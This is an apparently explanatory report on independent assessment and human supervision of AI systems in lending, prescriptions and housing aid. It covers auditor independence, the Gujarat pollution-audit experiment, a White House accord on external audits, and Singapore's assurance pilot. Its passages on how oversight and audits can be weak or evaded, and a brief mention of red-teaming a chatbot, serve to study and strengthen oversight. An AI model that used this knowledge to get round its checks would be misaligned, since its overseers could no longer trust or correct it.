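# Independent Checks and Human Supervision of AI in Banking, Healthcare and City Services

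## Who builds, who checks and who supervises an AI system

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or prepare decisions about individuals, such as who gets credit or which family receives help first. Someone who did not build the system can test it, and a person can supervise its decisions once it is in use. Both kinds of control are older than AI. Outside accountants examine company books, and junior doctors treat patients under a senior colleague before they practise alone.

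A self-employed decorator applies for a bank loan, and a model estimates how likely she is to repay it. If the estimate is wrong, she might be refused a loan that she would have repaid. A man asks for more blood pressure tablets, and a program either renews his prescription or refers him to a doctor. An error might leave him on a drug that no longer suits him. A city has more households asking for housing aid than it can help, so a system ranks them by need. A household that the system ranks too low waits longer and may never learn why.

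### The parties

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system. The deployer is the bank, hospital or public agency that uses it in its work. A clinic will usually buy its renewal program from a software company, but a large bank may build its own lending model and so be both developer and deployer. Within one organisation, the same people may also fill both roles. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) tests a method for assessing AI systems on a housing-aid tool at a public agency with more than 1,000 employees. Three of the seven people interviewed there had helped to design the tool, build it and put it into service.

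An outside assessor, a person or organization independent of those who built and run the system, tests it and reports on it. The human supervisor, who normally works for the deployer, follows the system's decisions as they are made and can change or stop them. This is a credit officer for the loan, a doctor or pharmacist for the prescription, and a caseworker for the housing list. Regulators write or enforce the rules that the developer and deployer must obey.

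The person affected by a decision has the most to lose but usually has less say than anyone else involved. People do not always know that an automated system took part in a decision about them. In the housing pilot, Kim and colleagues spoke to a leader, the builders and three staff members who used the tool, but to nobody who needed housing.

### Degrees of independence

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the US digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), sorts checks on AI systems into low, medium and high independence from the builder. Independence is low when a developer examines its own system, though the developer has the best access to code, data and staff. Many companies divide this internal work among three groups of their own employees, called the "three lines of defense": the people who build a product manage its risks, a risk or compliance team gives them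 rules and tools, and internal auditors review whether the arrangement works. At medium independence, a credible checker with little stake in the result verifies what the company says about its system. At high independence, nobody limits what the assessor may investigate or how they describe the findings.

Bogen places a check on this scale by looking at who chooses the systems and the questions, who decides whether the findings are published, and whether the checker hopes for a long relationship with the client. NASA, which has a separate programme for checking mission software, uses a definition of independence from the engineering body IEEE. NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) lists technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence requires the checkers to form their own judgement of the product, managerial independence requires them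 to belong to an organisation that picks its own tests and timetable, and financial independence requires their budget to come from outside the development organisation. An assessor can easily have some of these and lack another. If the company that sells the renewal program pays a testing firm and leaves it free to choose every test, the firm has managerial independence but no financial independence.

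People often use the terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" for these roles, but the definitions conflict. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, defines the first party as whoever provides the thing being examined. Work by a consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first-party. A second party has a user's interest in the thing, such as a hospital testing software that it may buy or a regulator acting to protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Bogen describes another convention, common in research on AI audits, in which the second party is a reviewer under contract to the company. Consistent with this convention, the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, uses "third-party" only for journalists, independent researchers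 and others who have no contract with the organisation they examine.

Two recent definitions are wider. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, applies the term to organisations outside the developer and deployer, regardless of who pays them. Kim and colleagues count anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this includes a separate department of the same bank, although the paper elsewhere contrasts third-party work with internal assessment.

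| Who does the checking | Third party if outside the team that builds and deploys | Third party if outside the developer's and deployer's organisations | Third party if independent of the provider, with no user interest | Third party if no contract with the organisation examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan model's own builders | No | No | No | No |
| A separate validation team in the bank that built the model | Yes | No | No | No |
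| A clinic checking the renewal program that it uses | Depends which staff do it | No | No | No |
| A firm that the developer pays but does not control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A regulator acting for consumers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A university researcher with no ties to the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement matters most for the bank's validation team and the paid firm, because they do so much of the actual checking. Under the literal Carnegie Mellon wording, a bank could call its validators "third party" and mislead a reader who had the international standard in mind. Validators inside the bank are not outside assessors in the sense defined above. A paid firm can be one if the developer does not control its work, though its fee remains a reason for caution. Independence also does not guarantee impartiality. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control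 and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, so a competitor of the developer might well be independent without being impartial.

### Assurance, audit and validation

The names for the checks are about as unsettled as the names for those who do them, and Bogen warns that people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Assurance is the broadest term and means gathering and judging evidence, at any stage of a system's life, that the system and the process behind it do what their makers claim. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can do this work too, not only specialist firms, so the word "assurance" alone doesn't imply that a check is independent.

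An audit is a form of assurance in which someone examines a system against set criteria, usually once it is in use, and reports the findings. Auditors need to define the criteria before they start so that they know what information to collect. Kim and colleagues draw their distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. For them, an audit focuses on a system's results, takes place mostly after deployment and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. An auditor of the housing system might compare a year of rankings with the city's published priorities. Someone doing assurance would also ask how the city chose its data and whether a ranking was useful to the caseworkers.

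"Validation" means different things in different fields. In banking, it means reviewing whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie, and bank supervisors have long had expectations about who should do it. In medicine, it means testing a model's accuracy on patient data, and it is called external validation when the data come from places or people not involved in building the model. Software engineers distinguish validation from verification. NASA describes verification as checking whether the team is building the product right, and validation as checking whether it is building the right product. A prescription-renewal program that follows its written rules exactly would pass verification, but it should fail validation if those rules ignore the patient's kidney function, which some blood-pressure drugs can affect.

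An incompetent assessor's report is of little use. Accreditation addresses this problem through formal recognition by an authorised body that an assessor is competent and impartial. In the United Kingdom, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most testing stops before an AI system makes live decisions, which is when supervision begins. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper concentrates on real-time oversight because someone can still act before an output takes effect.

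There are two main ways to arrange human supervision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The two differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the doctor who oversees prescription renewals is called away for an afternoon, requests pile up and patients wait under the first arrangement, while under the second the renewals go out, including any that she would have stopped.

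*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the type of human supervision to the risk. It recommends a human in the loop for tools that support clinical decisions and a human on the loop for financial fraud detection, where approving each output would slow the work. It also describes a "human in command", who keeps authority over the system's objectives. The paper's definition of "in the loop" doesn't require approval of every output, because it includes any real-time feedback that guides or corrects the system. A deployer that says it keeps a human in the loop may therefore have that person approve only some cases.

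A person may approve a system's output without exercising judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If a credit officer approves the decorator's refusal chiefly because the model produced it, the decision is in effect automatic, as the EDPS observes. Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS says effective oversight requires four things of the supervisor, namely a working means of overriding the system, enough information to judge its output, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the job. A caseworker might meet the first three conditions and still approve the rankings without scrutiny if her manager counts only how many files she closes.

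Supervisors may also have to answer for the result. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur, Diana, whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions the model, flags suspect outputs and makes sure they are corrected. Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. In a toolbox launched in November 2026, the United Nations also asks cities to assign responsibility throughout an AI project, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions*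 (2026). Officials who use software to decide which roads to repair first, for instance, must be able to assess its recommendations and explain their own choices.

### The two-part proposal

In the simplest version of the proposal to combine the two controls, an outside assessor tests the system before release. The deployer then starts using it under close human supervision and loosens that supervision once the system's record justifies it. The supervised period is the first stretch of real use, when people review all or many of the system's decisions. Before this period, the deployer can also run the system in shadow mode, where it processes live cases but its outputs don't affect anyone.

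An assessor might test the loan model on several thousand past applications and report how often it was wrong. Credit officers would then approve every decision for some months, and later perhaps only large loans and a random sample of the rest. The city could have caseworkers review household rankings for much longer, because a wrongly ranked household cannot easily show that the ranking was wrong.

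Most of the current policy debate is about outside testing. The campaign group Fathom wants licensed expert organisations to do it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard, and AI companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and a clearer legal position. CDT lists other proposals, including independent audits for certain uses, a single testing body, government approval before release and outside assessors embedded in AI companies.

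A system that tests well still needs a supervisor, because the assessor and the supervisor see different cases. The assessor works in advance with a sample of the cases that might arise, and so can run checks that a supervisor can't. The assessor can submit the decorator's application twice, changing only her postcode, and see whether the score moves. The assessor can also include hundreds of dangerous drug combinations in the test set without harming any patient, and can detect a slight but consistent disadvantage to one group across thousands of applications that no single application would reveal.

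The supervisor sees the cases that come in, including those that nobody thought to put in the sample. An assessor who tested the renewal program in spring could not have included a safety warning that came out in autumn. The EDPS gives an example close to the housing list, a benefits claim in which the income records contradict what the applicant declared, or in which the hardship is real but undocumented. In either case, a caseworker can telephone the family. She can also notice drift, at least if someone collects her corrections and looks for a pattern. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because the data, the users or the world have changed.

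An AI system should also be tested before people start supervising it. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect thorough testing when they expect people to catch errors later, and it wants oversight to complement sound systems, not to make up for bad ones. A supervisor who inherits an untested lending model has to find its most common faults in decisions about real applicants. If the model has been properly tested, she at least knows which kinds of application it handles badly and can spend more time on them. The assessor can then include the cases she corrects in the next test.

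## Why a developer's own tests may not be enough

Developers test their systems before selling them, and they know those systems better than anyone else does. The argument for having someone else test them again, which can apply even to an honest company, is that the developer gains from a favourable result, knows more than the buyer, chooses the test data and has blind spots that its tests are likely to share.

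### The developer's position

The company that sells the prescription-renewal program earns more when clinics believe the program is safe. A poor test result delays the launch and gives competitors something to quote. This can affect testing even if nobody falsifies a number, because a team with a launch date will probably look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one. Errors may also harm the developer less than they harm other people. The developer's customer is the clinic, and a patient who stays on an unsuitable drug may never find out that a program renewed it. A bank that builds its own loan model is in a somewhat better position, since it loses money when borrowers default and so has a reason to find those errors. It has less reason to look for reliable people whom the model turned away, and if it refuses the decorator, it will never find out whether she would have repaid.

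The clinic sees a demonstration and a sheet of figures. The developer also knows which earlier versions failed, which patients it left out of the test and which results its own staff disputed. Publishing more narrows the gap, but the developer still decides what to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but people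 who read only the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

A developer's choice of test data can unintentionally make a system look better than it is. Suppose the developer tests the renewal program on 10,000 past requests, 300 of them from patients with kidney disease. The program gets 60 of those 300 wrong and makes 97 mistakes in the other 9,700. The developer can truthfully advertise 98.4% accuracy, even though the program got one in five of the kidney patients' requests wrong. A Stanford HAI policy brief on validating claims about AI similarly warns against testing a model on a narrow task, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claiming it has a broad ability, such as reasoning. A clinic might also overgeneralize by assuming that the 98.4% figure holds for its own patients, who may be older and sicker than those in the test.

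Even well-meaning developers have blind spots. If the designers of the renewal program forgot that some patients also get drugs from a second doctor, they will probably forget to test for it too. The Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton (Princeton CITP) gives such blind spots as one reason for outside evaluation of general-purpose AI, along with freedom from company interests. Outsiders bring a wider range of expertise, which better matches the range of ways people will use a system. An outsider with the same training and habits as the developer's engineers would add less.

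A second team inside the same company can find many blind spots, and better disclosure can leave the buyer better informed, but neither removes the company's interest in the result. That is the main reason Kim and colleagues designed their assurance method for third parties.

### What happened when polluters hired their own auditors

A developer can still influence the tests when it hires an outside firm to run them. A testing firm that hopes for more work next year has a reason to please its client, and a developer that expects a harsh report can look for a more lenient firm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists have tested how much this matters and what a different arrangement would change.

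In 1996 the state's High Court ordered industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes air and water samples, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board. The rules require audit teams to have technical degrees and to renew their certificate from the board every two years. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose the certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

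In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution board to change the audit system for 233 plants, chosen at random from 473, and left it unchanged for the other 240. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

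Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the engineering colleges take measurements at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement. The table gives the results for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lottery |
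| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Did repeat readings affect the auditor's pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under ordinary audits, far too many readings fell just within the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%.

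Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant that had hired it directly. The reform therefore cannot have worked only by attracting more honest firms.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts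 and many of them stayed above the limit. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one produced the results. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think that the changes depend on each other. A lottery achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for sampling, and a generous fee without repeat readings still allows bribery.

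### How far the result applies to AI

It is safer to assume that AI testers share the auditors' incentives than that the effect would be the same size. A firm that tests a loan model for the bank that built it also depends on its client for repeat business. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors, but they cite supporting evidence from credit ratings, which rest more on judgement than on measurement. In 2011, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

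Pollution is easier to audit than most AI systems in one respect, because a particulate reading has a unit and a legal limit. Some AI measurements are almost as easy to check. If the developer keeps a version of the renewal program unchanged, a second assessor can easily rerun a sample of the first assessor's cases and compare the error rates. The housing list is harder to audit because two competent assessors could disagree about whether a ranking reflects the city's priorities, and repeating the test would not show which of them had been too lenient.

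The pollution board could also punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. An AI developer that receives a bad report might face no comparable threat, in which case more truthful testing might not lead to a better system. The fall in pollution in Gujarat is therefore a weaker guide to AI than the increase in truthful reporting.

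The customer's motives may also differ. Gujarat's plants bought audits because the law required them to, and many wanted the cheapest acceptable report. A hospital that commissions a test before buying the renewal program has good reason to want an accurate result. Once it has signed a five-year contract and publicly praised the program, its interests move closer to the developer's.

### What independence requires

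An assessor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it is allowed to see, who controls publication and whether it helped to design the system. The Gujarat experiment provides direct evidence on selection and payment. The other conditions matter because the developer knows more about the system than outsiders do, and because people find it hard to judge their own work.

A developer that chooses its own assessor can avoid strict ones. A regulator or an industry body could instead assign an assessor from a list, and proposed laws to license verifiers would help decide who belongs on it. Assigning assessors purely at random would suit AI less well than it suits pollution sampling, because an expert in credit models may know nothing about drug interactions. Choosing at random among firms with the right expertise would keep most of the benefit, provided there are enough of them.

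The developer can still ultimately pay for the audit, for instance through a levy on every company in the market, as long as the fee does not depend on the result and the developer cannot withhold future payment. A fee too low to cover the necessary tests, as in Gujarat, is a warning sign in itself.

An assessor's access to a system determines which faults they can find. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and look at outputs. They could resubmit the decorator's application with a different postcode, but they would not learn that the training data contained hardly any self-employed people, which might explain a whole class of errors. In comments on a California AI working group's draft report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cited *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) for the argument that rigorous evaluation needs information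 about how developers train and deploy a system. This problem especially affects outside assessors, because a developer can refuse them material that its own auditors would routinely get.

Giving an assessor deeper access makes the findings harder to publish, because the assessor then sees trade secrets and perhaps patient records. A developer can reasonably ask to remove these details. But if the developer can also block the findings, the public will see mostly favourable reports and cannot know how many others were withheld.

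An assessor who helped to design a system or its safeguards would be assessing their own work. This creates a difficulty when assurance aims to improve a system as well as judge it. For example, someone who advised the city in March to add a data source to its housing tool will be judging that advice in September. The city could use a different assessor for the second visit, but that person would not know the tool and would have to start again.

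These conditions leave out the repeat readings that were part of the Gujarat reform. Even a fully independent assessor can be careless, and someone has to check a sample of the work to detect that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers the most powerful general models, not loan models or housing tools, but it is a prominent example of an agreement that promises independent assessment without defining "independent". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board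 committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The report goes to a committee of the company's own board, whereas Gujarat's auditors at least had to send theirs to a regulator. The four layers, as Mascellino summarises them, include no terms on access, publication or earlier design work.

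Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who is qualified to assess, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She imagines a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped design and issues a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may assess could bring it business. Her criticism is still correct on the points readers can check against the accord's terms.

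Her remedies deserve more caution. She asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. All of these would still let the developer choose and pay its assessor, as clients of assurance firms normally do. Gujarat already required qualifications and certificates, and its auditors misreported anyway. Independent review is the most promising of these remedies because it could work like the repeat readings.

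Anthropic has gone beyond the accord on access and publication. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that in October 2026 the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that it cannot veto their conclusions. It can require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time and partly because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses.

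### The case for insiders

Many developers would reply that outsiders should not lead the testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of large AI developers, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, with third parties complementing it where appropriate. Its members have an obvious interest in that arrangement, but the argument has merit. For example, a bank employee who has reviewed several versions of a loan model knows where earlier ones failed, which an outsider with three weeks and a folder of documents would have to learn from her. US bank regulators likewise care more about the rigour of a review than about the reviewers' place in the organisation.

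Outside reviews can also be shallow. Kim and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that auditors who concentrate on a model's outputs fail to understand how the system works within its organisation. An assessor could confirm that the housing tool ranks families correctly without discovering that caseworkers are using last week's list. Competition on price makes reviews shallower when the client only wants a certificate.

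A shallow review might do more harm than none if people trust it. Desai warns that customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Readers can even assume an audit took place when nobody claims to have done one. METR had to explain, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had never intended to claim it had audited anything. Miranda Bogen and Matt O'Shaughnessy, writing with a colleague for CDT in September 2026, support outside assessment in principle but warn that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's law on audits of hiring software, which was apparently too narrow in scope to change much.

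Gujarat's pollution board knew the audits were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review, so the plants were paying for reports that the regulator hardly used. A small clinic is easier to mislead, because it has no inspectors of its own and may never see a second measurement. Its doctors might also supervise the renewal program less closely once they hear an outside firm has passed it.

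These objections are strongest against outside checks that are cheap, narrow or under the developer's control. They do not resolve the problem of incentives, since an insider's knowledge is of limited use to a clinic if the insider's employer decides what the clinic is told. The Gujarat design suggests a way to combine inside and outside testing. The developer's staff could do most of the tests, and an assessor they did not choose could repeat a random sample of them and add cases in which a mistake would harm the patient or applicant rather than the developer.

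## How an outside assessor tests an AI application

An independent assessor has to decide what to test, how to gain access to the system and which answers count as wrong. In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA and the foundation later published a detailed case study of each test, showing how the participants made these decisions.

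AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes tests of 17 AI applications involving 33 organisations, about half from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions. Each application had to contain a large language model (a general model trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and write language) or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It also had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the testing firm could not have built or deployed it. Sixteen of the applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop. Only five served customers or the public, and the others helped staff with work such as summarising documents.

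### The application and the model inside it

The pilot tested whole applications because its organisers thought too much AI testing had focused on the general models inside them. Suppose the clinic's prescription-renewal program uses another company's general model. The program looks up the patient's record, sends part of it to the model with instructions, checks the answer against a list of permitted drugs, and sends a renewal or a referral. Even if the model reads records perfectly, the program might make errors that testing the model alone would miss, such as fetching the record of another patient with the same name or cutting off a long medication list before the relevant drug.

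Conversely, the model might suggest an unsuitable drug, but the list of permitted drugs would stop the program from acting on it. The seriousness of a mistake also depends on the setting. An invented detail that merely annoys an employee at an internal helpdesk could harm a patient. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study of a health chatbot, reports that fixed test sets were inadequate for this kind of application, and that its interfaces and added components made testing it quite different from testing a model. A clinic that has seen only the model's published scores therefore knows little about how safely the program renews prescriptions.

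### Agreeing what to test

Developers often describe their systems in terms that nobody can test, such as "safe renewals." A testable claim would be that, for adults taking one of 40 listed drugs, the program renews a prescription only when the clinic's written criteria allow it and refers every other request to a doctor. The scope then specifies the program version, the languages and patient groups covered, and any features the assessor will leave out.

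Next, the assessor lists the ways the program could do harm. It could renew a drug the patient should have stopped taking, or refer so many requests that patients run out of tablets while they wait. Some pairs in the pilot began with a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated each one for their application. Others began by asking what mattered most to the deployer and the people affected, which was often quicker but could mean having to justify their choices afterwards. The most common concern was inaccurate, incomplete or unstable output.

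Each deployer in the pilot defined the risks that mattered most to it, and the pairs tested some of them in the time available. This is sensible when a company wants to improve its own product, but less satisfactory as a check on the company, because the deployer can leave out the risk it least wants examined.

Each risk also needs a precise measure. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common score for how well an answer fits its source material. A strict definition requires the source to support everything in the answer, while a looser one requires only that the answer not contradict the source. If the renewal program writes that a patient tolerates his tablets well and the record doesn't mention this, the sentence fails the strict test but passes the looser one.

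The assessor then needs access to the application. Ten of the testing firms used their own testing software, but installing it inside a deployer's network was difficult in such a short project. They could work from outside if the application accepted requests over the internet, or if the deployer could send them anonymised inputs and outputs. At least two deployers gave the testing firm access to a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing without affecting real users.

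### Building and running the test cases

Participants' biggest difficulty was finding suitable test cases. The table shows how many of the 17 tests each obstacle affected.

| Obstacle | Tests affected |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating relevant test data | 13 |
| Slow or limited access through the application's interface | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions | 5 |
| No detailed view of the steps inside the application | 4 |
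| Getting time from human experts | 4 |
| Getting the same result twice | 3 |

Past cases are realistic, but someone often has to remove names and add the correct answers, and the rarest dangers may be missing. For the renewal program, an assessor might take 300 past requests and ask two doctors to decide separately what should have happened to each. She could then make some requests harder by deleting a kidney result or changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, and check whether the program detects the problem. Resaro, a firm that tested an anti-money-laundering assistant, did something similar when it took 100 ordinary queries, removed values and inserted numerical and logical errors.

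Assessors have to invent other test cases. For Changi Airport's chatbot, a firm called Guardrails AI made up several types of user and had a language model write many questions they might ask. A second firm attacked the same chatbot with thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. Standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed ways to mark the answers, were useful mainly for detecting general hazards such as offensive content. They could not show whether an answer drawn from a deployer's own documents was right.

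A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one run of each case is not enough. If the renewal program mishandles a particular request one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the fault. Ten runs reduce that chance to about 11%.

Planning took up so much of the pilot that most firms ran only a few hundred cases, although two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many tests needed 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. That is little work, but even 300 cases without an error would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. These deployers were willing to let outsiders in, and an assessor sent by a regulator to a reluctant company would probably face more obstacles than the table shows.

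### Grading the answers

A short script can check whether the program renewed the right dose, but it can't easily check whether a letter to the patient is clear. A doctor could judge that but may not have time to read 5,000 letters. The testing firm therefore used a language model as a grader in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests (the AI Verify Foundation gives both figures). Human reviewers took part in about as many.

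The assessor gives the grading model the source material, the application's answer and a requirement, such as that a letter must not promise a cure. The assessor then asks the model whether the answer meets the requirement and why. The grades depend heavily on how the assessor words the instructions, and it can be hard to tell why the model gave a particular answer a failing grade. Leigh Bates of PwC, a professional services firm that sells this kind of testing, says in the pilot's report that a grader may be biased if it is from the same model family as the application, although PwC had not observed this in its own assessments.

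To calibrate a grader, experts mark a sample of the same answers, preferably without seeing its grades, and the assessor compares the two sets. Shahul E.S. of Ragas, a firm that advised participants in the pilot, recommends collecting the experts' reasons too, because "fail" alone doesn't help anyone correct the grader. Where the grades differ, the assessor rewrites the grader's instructions, then tests them on new answers in case they work only for the first sample. Later updates to the grading model can change its behaviour without anyone noticing, so the assessor needs to repeat the comparison from time to time.

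Overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader when errors are rare. Suppose experts find mistakes in 10 of 100 letters. The grader catches four of those and wrongly fails two good letters, so it agrees with the experts on 92 of the 100. But it misses six of the ten faulty letters, and its results alone would put the error rate at 6% instead of 10%. An assessor who uses a grader should report its missed errors and false alarms separately.

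### Standard Chartered's client emails

PwC used a grader of this kind to test a tool that drafts emails to investment clients of Standard Chartered, an international bank. The tool combines a client's data and preferences with recommendations from a separate algorithm and the bank's view of the markets. A relationship manager then reviews the draft. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the test focused on compliance with the bank's internal rules and on its reputation, including the accuracy of the emails. The bank also listed leaks of confidential data and unfair treatment of customers as risks, but the test did not cover them.

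The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles with two draft emails for each, and the two organisations then created more, including some for unusual clients. PwC measured how often a draft contradicted its source data or included something the data did not support. To check stability, it compared several drafts from the same inputs using a standard text-similarity score. It also turned the tool's instructions into a checklist, with items such as whether an email contained promissory language, and had the grader mark each draft against it. Human experts marked some drafts by the same criteria to check the grader.

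A checklist based on the tool's instructions shows whether the tool follows them, but not whether the bank forgot to prohibit something. In this respect, the exercise was closer to what NASA calls verification than to what it calls validation. The expert reviewers might have noticed a missing prohibition, but they read only a subset of the draft emails. The bank's staff also ran the tool themselves and sent the drafts to PwC, and an assessor who works this way has to trust that nobody reran a prompt to get a better email.

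PwC spent about 520 hours on the test and the bank about 100, far more than was usual in the pilot. Running the language models cost only a few hundred dollars. Both organisations also needed considerable time for contracts and internal risk reviews before they could start. The error rates are confidential, and the case study mentions only insights into the tool's "strengths and ambiguities". PwC's *Building trust in AI* (2025) refers to published findings, but the publicly available ones concern how to test such a tool, not how well this one performed.

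### Changi General Hospital's colonoscopy summaries

An assessor who grades only the final answer can miss an error that happened to do no harm. Several such errors turned up in the test at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore. The hospital's application reads the reports from a colonoscopy and the related tissue samples, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends follow-up under a US guideline. The hospital hoped to use it widely without having a person verify every summary. It already had an automatic score for summary quality, but was unsure whether the score matched expert judgement. A general score like this may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

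AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, the testing firm, used about 100 anonymised past reports for which the hospital's team and experts had written down the correct facts and recommendation. SoftServe checked the application's facts and recommendations separately. It also wrote the guideline as a computer script to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. The scripts graded the results without a language model, and the test took around 30 hours.

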